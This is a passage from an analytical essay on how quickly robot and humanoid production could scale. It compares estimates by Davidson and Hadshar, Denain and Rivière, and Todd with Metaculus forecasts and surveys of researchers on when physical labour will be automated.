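The factor of three is the most doubtful because it comes from comparing the best firms with the average one, and the best firms may have better machines as well as better management. Still, if physical work could grow tenfold without robots, the limit in the formula above would rise from 1.43 to about 14 times today's output. A long wait for competent robots would then matter much less.

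People can only work so fast, so further growth would need robots. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a network of factories that together produce every part and machine needed to build more factories, rather than a single robot that copies itself. They make two rough estimates of how quickly such a network could double in size.

One estimate is based on existing factories. In 2022, US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The source note misprints both figures as billions.) If all of that output went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Abundant AI management might make the doubling two to four times faster.

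The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and was twice as productive as the average person, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that fast would mean building new factories in weeks, at enormous cost, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it because AI would take over the expensive planning and design.

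Both methods give a doubling time of roughly a year, although the note gives "a few years" in one place. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Both methods assume that AI can already control a robot as well as people control their own bodies, so they estimate how fast the industrial explosion would go once competent robots exist, but not when it would start.

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on that knowledge by then, since automating those jobs is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

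Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Across the whole economy, production has to double about three times for costs to halve. Davidson and Hadshar expect that halving the cost of robots will take between one and five doublings. Each time the cost halves, the robots can multiply twice as fast.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and costs halve after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that nine months. After 18 doublings, or just under six years, there are about 260,000 times as many robots, and the number doubles in less than a week. If the first doubling takes two years and costs halve only after every five doublings, reaching that speed takes nearly 20 years and requires about 34 billion times as many robots as at the start. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of humanoids could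 grow only about a billionfold before they ran short of solar energy. At that limit, the number of robots in the slower case would still take about 11 days to double.

Any equipment that stayed slow or expensive to build would hold up the rest. Davidson and Hadshar admit that their calculation leaves this out.

The final stage is nanotechnology. Smaller machines can work and reproduce faster. Davidson and Hadshar argue that the number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and populations of rats, which are stronger and cleverer, in about six weeks. But fruit flies produce only more fruit flies, and nobody knows whether machines that could build everything in a modern economy could multiply as quickly.

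Davidson and Will MacAskill argue in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger in physical industry than in software. One likely reason is that a factory can copy itself without any new ideas, whereas each advance in AI may take more research than the last.

### How fast companies could build robots

If robots became competent without an intelligence explosion, ordinary companies would have to manufacture them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Denain and Rivière, who also graded robots' abilities for Epoch AI, estimate how quickly companies could do this. They assume that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027 and that human engineers and managers run the expansion.

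| Type of robot | Built in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Yearly output by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million achievable, 8–15 million plausible |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No final estimate |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | No final estimate |
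| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million possible |

Extending the trend for humanoids would give about 75 million a year by 2031, far more than the estimate in the table. Denain and Rivière distrust that trend because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or publicity.

Another way to estimate humanoid production is to look at how production responded to earlier emergencies. During the Second World War, the yearly growth of American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Synthetic rubber production grew 4.65-fold a year, but even with wartime funding it took four years to build the industry. Applying a similar acceleration to humanoids gives 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030. The final estimate is lower because it also accounts for factories and parts.

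A new factory would take 6–9 months to build in China with unlimited money, and usually two years or more elsewhere. American companies could convert a car plant in 6–10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 very large factories and 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run them, which is a small workforce for a major industry.

Parts are a bigger problem, especially reducers. These are precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one, and a humanoid typically has 20 to 40. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year. A simple humanoid needs six, so even if robot makers bought them all, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase reducer production 10–30-fold by 2030, enough for 5–15 million humanoids a year.

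This estimate is for robots with simple hands. Dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs, cutting the estimate from 5–15 million robots to about 2–5 million. So if Brooks is right that useful robots need human-like dexterity, they would come later and companies would build fewer at first.

If ten million humanoids, a year's production, each worked 20 hours a day at human speed, they would do the work of about 25 million people. Billions of people do physical work, so companies would need to keep doubling output for several more years before robots did a large share of the world's manual labour.

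### What the robots would cost

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from a humanoid that costs $100,000 and yearly production of about 10,000. For solar panels, every doubling of production has lowered costs by about 20%, and he assumes the same for robots. After ten doublings, the cost would be

$100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ $11,000

Other industries have cut costs by between 5% and 40% per doubling. At 5%, the robot would still cost about $60,000 after ten doublings, and at 40% it would cost about $600. At 20%, its cost would fall almost to the $10,000 at which Epoch's model predicts very fast growth, but only once companies were building about 10 million robots a year. On Denain and Rivière's figures, that would happen around the end of 2030 at the earliest.

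Todd thinks the price of a humanoid robot could eventually fall to about $2,000, because it contains about a tenth as much material as a car. Even at $10,000, a robot that worked around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour to buy. He adds another 40 cents or so for maintenance and 3 cents for electricity. Running the AI might cost another $10 an hour at first, but he expects that cost to become negligible within six years.

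A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a forum post linking to Todd's essay, objected to his maintenance figure. The commenter argued that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and need several engines and transmissions. Todd accepted that hardware could cost twice his estimate. Even then, the robot would be far cheaper than a worker in a rich country. The larger risk is that early robots break as often as Lee fears.

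Todd also estimates that converting car factories could raise robot production to roughly a billion a year, perhaps in less than five years. The world builds about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kg in total, and the estimate assumes that half of that capacity could be switched to making 80 kg robots. Without converted factories, getting from 10,000 to a billion by doubling every year would take 17 years.

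Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. Car factories have few of the tools needed to make small, precise joints. Another reader told Todd that robots would take 20 years to go from the laboratory to mass production. Building a billion humanoids a year would require 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times the present supply.

Kokotajlo gave two estimates in the forum discussion, one with only people in charge and one with superintelligent AI. With only people in charge, he expected robot production to grow much as US combat aircraft production did in the Second World War, when it increased about tenfold in a year or two. If robot production grew tenfold every year, it would go from 10,000 to a billion in five years.

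Todd pointed out that not even wartime production kept up that pace for five years. Among Denain and Rivière's wartime cases, synthetic rubber production grew fastest, increasing 4.65-fold a year. At that rate, reaching a billion robots a year would take seven and a half years, and at the 2.8-fold rate of fighter planes it would take 11.

Kokotajlo guesses that with superintelligence, robot production would reach a billion a year within about a year. He imagines AI studying everything the best manufacturers have learned and taking a week to plan how to refit existing factories. After six months of work, those factories would be making a million improved robots a year. He argues that bottlenecks can't be as rigid as people assume, because SpaceX seems to work about five times as fast as its competitor Blue Origin.

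Todd agreed that superintelligence might speed things up by another factor of five. But even SpaceX has to wait for its suppliers. Building a factory takes at least six months in China, so one year allows only one or two rounds of construction, including the factories that make reducers. Better planning could shorten this, and robots could work on building sites day and night, but it would take far more than good management to go from making a million robots a year to a billion in six months.

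### What forecasters expect

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has a series of robotics questions written with Epoch AI. In October 2026, its forecasters estimated that robots on sale would be able to assemble IKEA furniture on their own by November 2029 and build a personal computer by February 2030, and that general-purpose robots would be able to build a small house by August 2032. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain had put furniture assembly at the early research stage, so the forecasters expect very fast progress on it.

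The forecast date for robots that can build a personal computer had moved earlier. Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* showed August 2030 in June. Forecasters also raised their estimate of the chance that a video-learning robot would be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030, from 45% in October 2025 to 74% by July 2026 (Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*).

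An older Metaculus question (2024) is about a reliable and general household robot, which is closer to Levine's housekeeper. In October 2025 the estimate was August 2032, about two years later than Levine's median, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. Bettors on the prediction market Manifold were more optimistic, giving a 49% chance in December 2025 that such a robot would be developed before 2030 (*Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*).

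Only 16 people made the house forecast, and only 53 made the household robot forecast. A robot that builds one house in a demonstration would also be much less useful than one that builds houses every week.

Surveys of researchers give later dates for full automation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey in which the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047 and the estimate for full automation of labour was 2116. In an earlier survey, the estimate for full automation was 2164. The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 suggests that many researchers expect people to keep some jobs long after AI becomes very capable, although the wording of the survey questions may explain part of it.

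How researchers ask about robots can influence the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel to compare several scenarios for 2030. In the slowest, robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional human help. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* argues that even this scenario assumes very fast AI progress overall. The household part now seems less extreme, since robots have already done both chores in demonstrations.

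Few of these forecasts say whether they depend on an intelligence explosion:

| Forecast | Central date | Does it assume an intelligence explosion? |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: a million robots a month | End of 2028 | Yes |
| Metaculus: robots assemble IKEA furniture | November 2029 | Not stated |
| Levine: a robot that can run a house | About 2030 | No |
| Metaculus: a reliable household robot | August 2032 | Not stated |
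| Epoch AI podcast: hundreds of millions of robots | 2038 | No, but AI automates cognitive work first |
| Cotra: AI that needs no human labour | Within 10 years | No, but AI becomes much more capable |
| Survey of researchers: full automation of labour | 2116 | Not stated |

An unconditional forecast estimates P, which combines both possibilities. Metaculus forecasters gave the household robot about a 50% chance of arriving by August 2032. If q is 0.5, that forecast is consistent with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, which would mean that robots depend heavily on recursive self-improvement. It is equally consistent with a and b both being 0.5, which would mean that recursive self-improvement makes no difference.

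Conditional questions would separate these views. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot that asked 8 experts and 10 skilled forecasters how AI progress and its effects on society would change under several hypothetical scenarios. Metaculus could ask about the household robot twice, once assuming that AI has automated AI research by 2030 and once assuming that it hasn't. The difference between the two answers would directly estimate a − b.
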